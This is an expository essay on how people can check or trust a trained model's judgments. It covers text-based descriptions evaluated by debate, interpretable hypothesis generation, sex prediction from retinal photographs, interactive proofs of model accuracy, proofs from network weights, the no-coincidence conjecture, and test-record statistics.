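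Suppose people read the two rules and judge the description of the wolf-like dog to be 1,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels. In natural logarithms, that gives the description a lead of 6.9. If both rules fit the photographs equally well, the description has the higher total score, and people who have never heard of huskies can use it to label the dogs on grass.

With slightly different numbers, the wrong text scores higher, because the lead from plausibility is fixed while the sum grows with every photograph. Suppose there are 1,000 photographs. People who use the snow rule give the right label a probability of 0.99, because white ground is easy to see. Those who use the other text give it 0.98, because a few other breeds also look like wolves. The snow rule gains about 0.01 units per photograph, or 10 in all, which is more than the other text's lead of 6.9.

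A longer text could beat both, but the search would have to find it. It would say that huskies look like wolves and that all the huskies in the labelled collection happen to be on snow. This fits the labelled photographs at least as well as the snow rule, people would find it believable, and it would let them recognise a husky on grass.

### When the text is too long to read

Searching over texts is hard because words can't be adjusted in tiny steps, the way training adjusts a network's parameters to improve it. Christiano and Barnes suggested having people propose texts or amendments, and training a model to make similar proposals. The whole process would also have to cost little more than training a network on the file directly, or developers would have a strong reason to train the network instead.

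Christiano acknowledged that people who had read even the best few pages would probably forecast less well than someone who had spent years practising on the file. Barnes doubted that written descriptions of dogs could match the unconscious recognition that comes from seeing many examples, and suggested adding diagrams. She thought it much less clear how to help people follow instructions about something like protein folding, for which they have no trained eye.

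Christiano proposed letting the text grow into a library, perhaps trillions of words long. A model would produce any passage on request, so nobody would write out the whole library, and two debaters could quote short extracts to argue about what it implied for a particular case. This seems workable for predictions, since someone with a photograph of a wolf-like dog needs only the passages on wolf-like dogs.

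It is much harder to say how plausible the whole library is. If it made 1,000 independent statements, each with a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all being true would be about one in 23,000. Real statements are seldom independent, so the judge would need to know how they depend on one another, but she can consider only a few at a time.

A four-sided die shows why that may not be enough. Consider the statements that the next roll will be 1 or 2, that it will be 1 or 3, and that it will be 2 or 3. Each has a probability of one half, and any two are true together with a probability of one quarter, but all three can never be true at once. If we change the last statement to "1 or 4", each statement and each pair has the same probability as before, but all three are now true together a quarter of the time. A judge who examined the statements only singly and in pairs could not tell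 these cases apart.

Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate with Christiano and Dario Amodei, examined this problem with two colleagues in 2022. He pointed out that a model could also produce a series of statements that moves in small steps from huskies to ripe tomatoes. The judge then can't sort the library into separate topics and assess each by itself. One hope is that whenever a debater exploits such patterns to defend a bad library, the opponent has a short rebuttal, but no one has proved this. It helps that the search only has to compare versions of the library, so the judge could ask whether one changed passage makes the library more or less believable. But that passage might conflict with others anywhere in the library.

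Barnes also considered making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that a certain neuron responds to dogs' ears. People could then use the network to find ears even if they couldn't describe ears in terms of pixels. But the notes might be wrong. Someone could label a snow detector as a husky detector, and it would fit the labelled photographs as well as a real one. A person who examined its connections might notice that ears, tail and coat contributed nothing to it. Irving thought Z would probably end up as a network's weights, in which case the method would depend on how well people can interpret networks. Barnes described the whole scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

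### Plain-language hypotheses from thousands of texts

Social scientists have a more modest use for this kind of search. They may have thousands of headlines and their click counts, and want to know in plain words what attracts readers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, HypotheSAEs, that produces short hypotheses, for example that headlines get more clicks if they mention being surprised or shocked.

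An existing language model first turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning but that a person can't read. Movva and colleagues then train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to reconstruct the list using only a few active units out of about a thousand. Because so few units are active at once, each tends to respond to a single recognisable theme. A statistical procedure selects the 20 units that together best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model reads texts that activate each unit and describes what those texts have in common.

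Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this last step can lose. They measure a unit's predictive value S by the difference between the average outcome of texts that activate it and that of other texts. The value of a description is the same difference between texts that fit the description and texts that don't. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

S(description) ≥ S(unit) − δ.

Here δ depends mainly on how often the unit is active when the description fits, and how often the description fits when the unit is active. Suppose the unit is active for 5 per cent of texts, the description also fits 5 per cent, and the difference in outcome for the unit is 0.20. If each holds for 95 per cent of the texts where the other does, δ is 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, so the difference for the description must be at least 0.15. If that overlap is only 75 per cent, δ is 0.26, which is larger than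 0.20, so the formula no longer guarantees a positive difference for the description.

They compared the method with three others on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. For each collection, every method proposed 20 hypotheses, and a language model marked which texts fitted each one. NLParam, which Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues developed in 2024, trains a network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to describe the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses directly, and BERTopic groups texts by topic. For headlines and speeches, the table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. For reviews, the table gives the share of the variance in star ratings that the hypotheses explain.

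| Method | Headlines: which got more clicks | Reviews: star rating | Speeches: party | Statistically significant hypotheses, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 45 |
| NLParam | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 24 |
| BERTopic | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 20 |

The scores measure how well the written descriptions predict outcomes. To find what share of a model's accuracy remains once its judgment is put into words, one has to compare these scores with those of a model that predicts the same outcomes directly from the texts. An AUC of 0.69 for headlines might be close to the best possible, since clicks depend on much besides wording, or far below it.

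Longer lists predict better. For the speeches, counts of 300 telltale phrases from earlier research gave an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a list of 100 raised it to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, Democrats used the phrase "oil companies" more often, but that doesn't show whether they approved of the companies. The matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticises oil companies.

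A judge can check such a hypothesis one text at a time. She can read a headline and decide whether it mentions surprise. The claim that such headlines get more clicks then becomes a comparison of totals, and she can check a sample of the headlines behind them. Movva and colleagues tested the hypotheses on texts they had set aside beforehand, and required stronger evidence because they were testing 20 at once. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) proposes generating and testing a very large number of such concepts together.

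HypoGeniC's high score on the reviews came largely from hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates that the reviewer gave a low rating. This hypothesis predicts well because whoever applies it can already recognise disappointment, so the reader still supplies most of the skill.

Sparse autoencoders may not be essential to this work. Kantamneni et al. (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, matched the autoencoders' results on several tasks with simpler methods. *Position* (2025) replies that many methods work well for concepts one already knows, but that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for.

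All these methods choose hypotheses mainly for how well they predict, and people judge their plausibility afterwards. A similar method applied to the labelled dog photographs would probably produce the hypothesis that huskies stand on snow. A person who read that in a list could cross it out, but they couldn't do so while the rule was hidden in a network's parameters.

### Short rules that match complex models

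Sometimes a complex model doesn't need to be translated, because a short rule predicts about as well. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that this is common when the data are a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous offences. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score.

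Lesia Semenova, working with Rudin and others, offered the explanation that when many different models predict a set of outcomes about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. Noisy outcomes make this more common. If half of the people with identical records are arrested again and half are not, no model, however complex, can predict their outcomes better than a coin toss. A small table also limits how complicated a rule can be. Ten yes-or-no columns allow only 1,024 possible rows, so anyone could print the verdict for each on a few dozen pages.

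Some tables have no such rule. The DNA variants associated with height have such small effects that a rule using 20 typical ones would explain less than 0.1% of the variance. Rules for photographs are even harder to write, because a single pixel has no meaning of its own. In Rudin's tables, someone had already done much of the translation into words by choosing which columns to record.

### Telling sex from a photograph of the retina

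A *fundus photograph* shows the back of the eye, including the retina, its blood vessels and the pale disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on nearly 1.8 million such photographs to predict risk factors for heart disease. The network could also tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97, which eye specialists had not known was possible. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, published in 2025, reports experiments indicating that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

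The network's heat maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect its output, highlighted the optic disc and the fovea, the centre of sharpest vision. They did not show what differed there. Specialists suggested that it might be the distance between the disc and the fovea, the thickness of the optic nerve, the shape of the blood vessels, or even traces of mascara.

Yamashita and colleagues started with features that eye doctors could already name and measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* summarises what they found in young adults. Women's photographs had higher green and blue intensities, their optic discs were more oval, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. A formula combining such measurements reached an AUC of 0.779. Guessing gives 0.5, so the formula's advantage over guessing was about three fifths of the Google network's.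 The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different groups of people.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, instead began by training a network to classify retinal photographs by sex, using images from UK Biobank, a large British health study. It classified 82.9 per cent of the test photographs correctly. They then used it to test hypotheses. In most women, each cell uses only one of its two X chromosomes, and which one varies from cell to cell. This might create a patchwork in the retina that men don't have. People with Turner syndrome are female but typically have a single X chromosome, so they would lack the patchwork too. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classed them as men. It classed 33 of 36 as women, so Dieck and colleagues rejected the idea.

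To find out which parts of the photographs the network used, the researchers covered small patches of each one with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. In a set of 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80 per cent of cases, and covering the centre of the retina did in about half. The researchers then marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the positions, sizes and distances overlapped too much between the sexes to tell men from women. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with high scores, they noticed the angles between blood vessels near the disc, which did differ between the sexes.

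Dieck and colleagues then tried to teach this to people. An online quiz gave a short tutorial on visible features such as the angle between two veins on the nasal side of the disc. Participants practised on 50 photographs, with feedback after each, and then classified 50 more without feedback. The 210 people who finished were right 54 per cent of the time on average. That was significantly better than guessing, but their advantage over guessing was only about an eighth of the network's. Ophthalmologists did no better than the others. Combining the participants' answers raised accuracy to just 58 per cent.

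The best participants scored around 70 per cent, but this doesn't show that anyone had mastered the skill. If all 210 had a 54 per cent chance of getting each photograph right, about three would score 70 per cent or more on 50 photographs by luck. Retesting the top scorers on new photographs would show whether they had learned more than the rest. However, Dieck and colleagues reported that people who took the test several times improved more clearly.

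Their quiz taught only some of the features in Yamashita and colleagues' formula. They had increased the contrast of the photographs, which removed most of the differences in colour. A computer also measures angles more precisely than a person can by eye. So the low scores have at least three causes: nobody has named some of the features, the quiz left out others, and people made errors in applying the ones it taught. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network uses further features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us".

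Some of what the network learned may not be worth putting into words. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, also trained a network on UK Biobank photographs and reached an AUC of 0.93. On photographs from elsewhere, its accuracy was 78.6 per cent overall, 85.4 per cent on healthy eyes and 69.4 per cent on eyes with disease at the fovea. In a mixed group of patients, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 with about 136,000 photographs. Part of the higher accuracy in UK Biobank may therefore depend on healthy eyes, or on how UK Biobank took its photographs.

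Heat maps do not reliably reveal the missing features. In *Learning from small data* (Berk, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), the maps looked plausible even for photographs that the network had misclassified. In January 2026, *Evolution of Oculomics* still said that human experts cannot discern sex in a retinal scan.

### Does every skill have a text?

Christiano thought that if methods such as debate work at all, text is in some sense universal, although the text for a complex set of beliefs might be far longer than the model that encodes them. Barnes was more doubtful, and thought the biggest problem for a written Z was that words may convey certain kinds of knowledge inefficiently.

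Christiano's view is plainly right in one sense, because a model is already a text, consisting of a list of numbers and instructions for combining them. At 500 numbers to a page, a model with 8 billion parameters would fill 16 million pages. A judge could check any single multiplication, and an opponent could lead her to a wrong one by repeatedly halving the computation. But these checks would only establish that the model gives a certain verdict. To decide whether the verdict is right, she needs statements whose plausibility she can judge, unlike "parameter 5,000,000,017 is 0.0132".

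How long a meaningful text has to be depends on who reads it. "A large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" is enough for people who can see and know what wolves look like. Barnes imagined a blind person with the same task, who would need extremely long instructions for calculating edges and shapes from the pixels. Changing the programming language adds at most a constant to a description's length, but here the reader's existing knowledge may account for most of the skill.

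This may explain the poor results with retinas. People have spent their lives looking at dogs, but few have learned to see the retinal features that a description could refer to. Practice with feedback changes the reader rather than the text, and 50 photographs is very little compared with the number the networks saw. A better experiment would give separate groups instructions of increasing length, with different amounts of practice, and test them all on the same photographs. If accuracy kept rising towards the network's, the skill could be taught.

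If accuracy levelled off at 60 per cent, the sceptics would have better evidence but not proof, because someone might still find better words. Success would be more conclusive, because a judge can test a text by giving it to people and counting how many new cases they get right. The texts we have for the retina pass this test only weakly. A judge who read them could check the part of a verdict that rests on vessel angles or the shape of the optic disc, but would have to take the rest on trust.

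## Proving that a trained model is accurate

A judge who can't put a model's skill into words may still be able to prove how often the model is right. Such a proof covers all the verdicts together, so it might show that the X-ray program classifies at least 95 per cent of patients correctly without giving a reason for any single verdict.

In *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, Shafer (2026) imagines a seller offering a buyer a model that is supposedly 80 per cent accurate. The buyer can check this figure by trying the model on a few hundred random cases whose right answers she knows. It is much harder to find out whether the cases are so difficult that no model of the same kind could do better, or whether the seller did a poor job.

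### Nearly the best in its class

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, defined what it would take for an untrusted prover, such as the seller, to convince a judge that a model is nearly as good as possible. Let L(h) be the probability that a model h gives the wrong answer on a random case. Let L(H) be the lowest error rate of any model in a class H, such as all decision trees of a certain size. The class is *PAC verifiable* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") if there is a protocol with two properties, whatever the distribution of cases and however small ε and δ are:

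- An honest prover has a probability of at least 1 − δ of getting the judge to accept a model with L(h) ≤ αL(H) + ε.
- A dishonest prover, even one with unlimited computing power, has a probability of at most δ of getting her to accept a model with a higher error rate than that.

Ideally α is 1, but some protocols only achieve α = 2. The judge and the honest prover must both be able to finish in a reasonable time.

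The prover does not have to show how he trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a perfect record of the training would not prove the model accurate, because training can go exactly as promised and still produce a poor model, for example if the data were skewed.

If some model in the class makes no errors, the judge hardly needs a protocol. She tests the offered model on about 1/ε<sup>2</sup> random cases and accepts it if its error rate is close to zero. If every model in the class makes errors, she has to know how large L(H) is, and she can't find out by trying them all.

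### A certificate that no model does better

For some classes of models, the prover can point to a few facts about the data that show every model in the class makes many errors. Suppose each rule in a class calls a spot on an X-ray malignant if it is larger than some threshold. The prover says that 10 per cent of all spots are malignant but smaller than 8 mm, and another 10 per cent are benign but larger than 12 mm. A threshold of 8 mm or more misclassifies all the small malignant spots, and a lower one misclassifies all the large benign spots. So if the prover's two figures are right, no threshold has an error rate below 10 per cent. The judge can check both figures with a few hundred random cases.

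Goldwasser and colleagues call this a *certificate of loss*. They proved that if the best threshold has an error rate of ℓ, the prover can always find two such groups that each make up ℓ/2 of the cases. The certificate may therefore prove a lower bound of only half the true minimum error rate, which is why the protocol has an α of 2.

A single threshold is so easy to learn that the judge gains nothing from the prover's help. But suppose 10,000 hospitals have different equipment, and each needs its own threshold. The judge would need cases from nearly every hospital to learn all the thresholds. In general, the number of cases needed for learning is proportional to the VC dimension d of the class of models, which is 10,000 here. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way.

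With a prover, the protocol goes as follows:

1. The prover trains a model h. For each hospital i, he also looks for two groups of cases, small malignant spots and large benign ones, that each make up a fraction ℓ<sub>i</sub> of all cases.
2. He sends the judge the model, the two cut-off sizes for each hospital and the fractions ℓ<sub>i</sub>, which add up to ℓ.
3. The judge estimates the model's error rate on random cases and rejects it if the rate is clearly above 2ℓ.
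4. She sorts further random cases into the 20,000 groups, plus one for everything else, and tests whether the groups are about as common as the prover said. If they aren't, she rejects the model, and otherwise she accepts it.

If the certificate is roughly right, every model in the class has an error rate of at least about ℓ, and the accepted model's error rate is at most about 2ℓ.

In step 4, the judge can test the groups' frequencies together instead of measuring each one. Suppose the prover says that 20,000 groups are equally common and cover all cases. Among 1,000 random cases, about 25 pairs should then come from the same group. If half the groups were really empty and the others twice as common, there would be about 50. She would notice the difference even though most groups contributed no cases. The number of cases needed for tests of this kind grows roughly as √d, while the number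 needed for learning is proportional to d.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the judge needs the prover's help. Without it, just finding out whether the best error rate is high or low would take nearly as many cases as learning.

The reduction in cases is less impressive for realistic numbers. In their analysis, the judge needs about √d log d / ε<sup>6</sup> cases, while learning needs about d/ε<sup>2</sup>. If we ignore constants and logarithms, checking to within 10 percentage points takes fewer cases than learning only when there are more than 100 million thresholds. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better test would reduce ε<sup>6</sup> to ε<sup>2</sup>. The honest prover also has to measure the groups very accurately, so he needs far more cases than someone who only wants to learn the thresholds.

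They proved that for another class of models, a prover can hardly help. The class is a random collection of models, each of which answers "no" for exactly half of a large set of inputs. If the right answer is always "yes", the best model is the one whose "no" answers fall on the rarest inputs, and the judge has to know in detail how common the inputs are to recognise it. If she insists on an α of 1 and a model from the class, she needs as many random cases as she would for learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Two groups of spots were enough to rule out most of the thresholds at once, but these models presumably have too little in common for a short certificate to do the same.

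### Hiding questions whose answers the judge knows

Sometimes the prover has better access to the data than the judge. Suppose each input is a string of n bits, and the prover can get the label of any string, while the judge sees only random strings with their labels. The judge wants to find *parities* that help predict the label. A parity indicates whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones.

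There are 2<sup>n</sup> sets of bits to choose from, and experts widely believe that no efficient method can find the right one from random examples when some labels are wrong. A well-known algorithm finds the right set quickly if it can get the labels of specific strings. The judge therefore runs this algorithm, and the prover supplies those labels.

To catch the prover lying, the verifier takes a few of her labelled strings and flips the bit at the same randomly chosen position in each. She combines the results into many new strings, and asks for the label of every string that differs from one of these by a single bit. Her original strings are among those she asks about, but the prover can't tell which. If he lies often, he will eventually give a wrong label for a string whose label she knows.

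The number of examples the judge needs in this protocol grows with n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removes this dependence. With the prover's help, the judge can find a parity that predicts the labels almost as well as the best one, using only a fixed number of random examples, however long the strings are. Without a prover, she would have to ask for the labels of strings she chose, and the number of questions would grow with n.

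Gur and colleagues also found a protocol for rules that depend on only k of the n bits, which takes about 2<sup>k</sup> examples. Another protocol covers a broad class of shallow circuits that nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples, even when one of the circuits fits the examples perfectly. Its guarantee is looser, because the accepted model's error rate may exceed the best circuit's by a factor that grows slowly with n.

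They also showed why the definition requires an efficient prover. If the honest prover could use unlimited computing time, a constant number of labelled examples would be enough for any class.

### Testing whether the cases follow a distribution

When the judge checks a certificate, she compares the distribution the prover describes with the one she samples from. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies this connection more generally.

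Comparing distributions in full is often hopeless. If each patient's record consists of 100 yes-or-no features, testing whether patients are spread evenly over all the possible records takes about 2<sup>50</sup> patients, or a million billion. Bun and colleagues ask only whether any rule in a limited class F can tell the two distributions apart. They measure the difference between distributions P and Q by

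dist<sub>F</sub>(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(f = 1) − Q(f = 1)| for any rule f in F.

For example, if F contains all small decision trees, the distance is large when one of those trees picks out a group of patients who are much more common under one distribution than the other. If F has VC dimension d, about d/ε<sup>2</sup> patients are enough to detect a distance of ε.

Bun and colleagues proved that a good test of this kind yields a PAC verification protocol in which the judge needs few samples. They used this to find new protocols for classes such as rules that pick out several separate boxes in a space of many measurements. The reverse also holds for some distributions if the protocol is *testable*. A testable protocol may assume a convenient distribution, but it must not accept a model if the data violate that assumption in a way that matters. The judge can therefore rely on the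 guarantee for an accepted model without having to trust the assumption.

### Proofs from the weights of a network

PAC verification treats the model as a black box and leaves a small risk of error. A proof that starts from the model's weights (its learned parameters) has no such risk, but it requires an exact definition of the task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on an easily defined task, naming the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, which were right on an average of 99.92 per cent of all possible lists.

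Each proof by Gross and colleagues has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, outputs a number no greater than the network's accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one particular network. This record makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so they measured length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

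The simplest program runs the network on all 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) lists and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes an estimated 140 trillion operations. Making the lists one number longer would multiply their count by 64, and four was the longest length for which this method was feasible.

To shorten the proof, the researchers studied how the networks find the largest number. A network of this kind gives each number in the list a weight, called attention, and its answer depends mainly on the numbers with the most attention. These networks had learned to give a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, and then to copy whatever they attended to. If the two largest numbers in a list are 40 and 31, the 40 gets roughly 67,000 times as much attention as the 31.

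The proofs use this structure. Because the network averages the contributions of the numbers it reads, it can't do worse on a mixed list than on the worst of certain simpler lists, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. So the program only has to check combinations of three numbers. Shorter proofs check only pairs, and replace parts of the network with simpler approximations. Wherever a proof leaves something unexplained, it has to assume the value that would reduce the network's accuracy most.

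| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proven, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Pairs of numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Pairs, without separating averages from variation | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Pairs, with two parts of the network simplified | 2 million | 61.0% |
| Pairs, with the same two parts simplified further | 2 million | 28.3% |

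Checking combinations of three instead of all lists makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it proves by less than five percentage points. The proofs after that are only a little shorter, and they prove much weaker bounds on accuracy.

The proven accuracy also depends on how the program uses information about the network. When it calculates the worst case for two parts of the network separately, it may combine worst cases that can't occur on the same list, which lowers the accuracy it can prove. Splitting one part into its average and a small variation avoids most of this loss, and raised the proven accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with a proof of about the same length.

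When Gross and colleagues compared networks under proofs of the same length, they could usually prove higher accuracy for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to grade explanations of a network, where a better explanation leads to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. It also cites work on these proofs by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

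The proofs are a poor way to find out how accurate these particular networks are. Anyone can write down random lists of four numbers and see which is the largest, so an ordinary test would give a figure much closer to the true accuracy than 70 per cent, with a small risk of error. The proofs are more interesting as a measure of how well someone understands the networks.

### Small errors that might add up

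The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call *compounding structureless errors*. The network computes its attention by multiplying four matrices, and the simple pattern describes their product with only a small error. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying saves work, but a proof must then allow for the worst way the four small errors could combine. That worst case is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting bound on accuracy was worthless.

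Simple addition shows the same problem. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 100. A network that can tolerate a total error of 10 will almost certainly be fine, yet a proof that uses only the size of the errors has to allow for 100. Adding up the errors would show that they cancel, but the proof was meant to avoid that long calculation. Like the number of recoveries in the registry, the total may depend on every item and have no shorter justification.

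Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-understandable explanation for why such errors don't accumulate. They had this trouble even with single-layer networks that lacked standard components of larger models. They suggest considering a typical case instead of the worst case, which would mean giving up strict proof for a *heuristic argument*, in which we assume that errors are unrelated unless we find a connection between them.

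### Must a striking regularity have an explanation?

The Alignment Research Center, which funded this work, hopes to explain networks with heuristic arguments. This is possible only if such explanations exist. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are 3s, but if 11 per cent were, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof.

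The centre's researchers turned this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which are built from simple operations that can each be undone. Let C be such a circuit that turns strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* states that there is an efficient program V, which reads a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

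- for every circuit C with property P, there is a π that makes V accept, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

A circuit that behaved randomly would be extremely unlikely to have property P. With n = 10, for instance, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect 1,024 such cases. The chance of finding none is about e<sup>−1024</sup>. Yet the circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some reason of this sort, which can be written briefly enough for V to check.

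An earlier version concerned circuits that always output 1. The centre's researchers dropped it partly because V could try a few random inputs without needing an explanation. Sampling doesn't help with property P, because when n is large, even a circuit with many exceptions has them on far too small a fraction of its inputs for random tests to find one.

If the figure of 99 per cent were 100, V would accept only circuits with property P, and π would amount to a proof. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists think is false. It would mean that even claims that no exception exists among exponentially many possibilities have short proofs. The weaker version allows V to accept some circuits without P. For example, a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the rest should produce about one exception on average, so it has roughly a 37 per cent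 chance of having none. V has to accept the circuits that have none, and it will probably also accept similar ones that have an exception. V's acceptance therefore gives a judge good reason to find the claim plausible, but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The conjecture doesn't conflict with Chaitin's view that the bits of Omega are true for no reason, because an irregular string is not a surprising coincidence. A trained network is more like the circuit that flips every bit. It makes far fewer errors than a network with random weights, and the Alignment Research Center wants to find the structure that explains this. Its researchers want computers to use such explanations, for example to estimate the risk of very rare failures. They don't expect people to understand the explanations. If the conjecture turned out to be false, they might lose faith in this approach.

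Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the centre, says he and his colleagues would abandon the conjecture if they learned that more than a tiny fraction of random reversible circuits had property P. A circuit having the property would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence. He considers this discovery very unlikely, because theorists already conjecture that such circuits are hard to distinguish from random shuffles.

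Later work has clarified the conjecture more than it has tested it. A March 2025 post, *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture*, offers a proof that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Refuting a stronger version would therefore also refute the weak version or the extra assumption. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, looked for a setting closer to real networks. They showed that very wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if the function applied at each unit is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets this condition only if it is shifted downwards. Without the shift, a regularity in the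 outputs may reflect the network's design and need no further explanation.

The centre has also moved towards a goal that is easier to test. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on its research, describes a "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that any quantity we can estimate by random sampling, we can estimate at least as well by analysing the structure of the computation. The team has been working on this for simple networks with random weights. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists the centre's progress report on the problem and a critique of its whole agenda.

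### What a proven accuracy leaves open

Even a strict proof of accuracy gives little information about a particular case. The proof based on combinations of three numbers establishes an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent, so the network could be wrong on up to 4.7 per cent of the lists, or about 790,000. The proof would still be valid if the network failed on every list whose four numbers are all below 29, since there are only about 707,000 of these.

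The networks seem to have a weakness of this kind, though a much smaller one. Gross and colleagues found that the part that copies numbers works reliably only for numbers above about 6. Lists of four numbers below that make up roughly 0.01 per cent of the total, so failing on all of them would hardly affect the accuracy. But someone who only needed the largest of four small numbers might find the network nearly useless.

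If a model has a proven error rate of at most e and a group makes up a share s of the cases, the error rate within the group can be as high as e/s. An X-ray program with a proven accuracy of 95 per cent could misclassify every patient with a disease that affects one in fifty of those X-rayed. By the same calculation, if the model is used at a new hospital where some kinds of case are up to three times as common, the error rate can be up to three times as high.

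No formula specifies which X-rays show cancer or which patients will come to the hospital, so no one can write down the claim that a proof from the model's weights would have to establish. PAC verification avoids this by using random patients with known diagnoses, but its guarantee depends on how the patients were chosen and whether the diagnoses are right. It also compares the model only with others in its class, and even the best of these may be a poor guide to diagnosing a particular patient.

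## Accepting a judgment on its test record

A judge who has no argument for a model's verdict can still accept it because the model has usually been right before. Hurricane forecasters already use a Google DeepMind model on this basis. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in early October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that it would head for southeastern Louisiana. The DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore as a Category 2 storm. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says that he doesn't know why the model gets the right answer and that this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

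### Building the record

The judge first has to define the task precisely enough to score. "Reads chest X-rays well" is too vague, but she could test whether the model can tell if an adult's X-ray shows pneumonia, using the diagnosis two specialists agree on after seeing the patient's other results. She should settle what counts as a right answer before the test begins, because people can usually find an excuse for a miss afterwards. The model then answers each case before it has any access to the outcome, and someone keeps all the answers, including the wrong ones.

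The cases also have to be new to the model and to the people who built it. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a program on the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and every version merely guesses. The best of them will typically get about 66 right, which looks like modest skill, but it will get only about 50 right on another 100 cases.

The judge should rely on the model only in conditions like those of the test. If all the test X-rays came from adults, she has no record of the model's accuracy on X-rays of children.

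### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a model makes no errors in n independent tests. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n tests, the judge can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, because any model with a higher error rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred tests without an error support a claim that the error rate is under 3 per cent, and a claim that it is under one in a million requires about three million. If a specialist needed one minute to establish the right answer to each case, three million cases would take about 25 years of full-time work.

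A few errors don't ruin a record, but they make it more expensive. At the same level of confidence, the figures are:

| Errors in n tests | Upper limit on the error rate | Tests needed to support "under 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17,000 |

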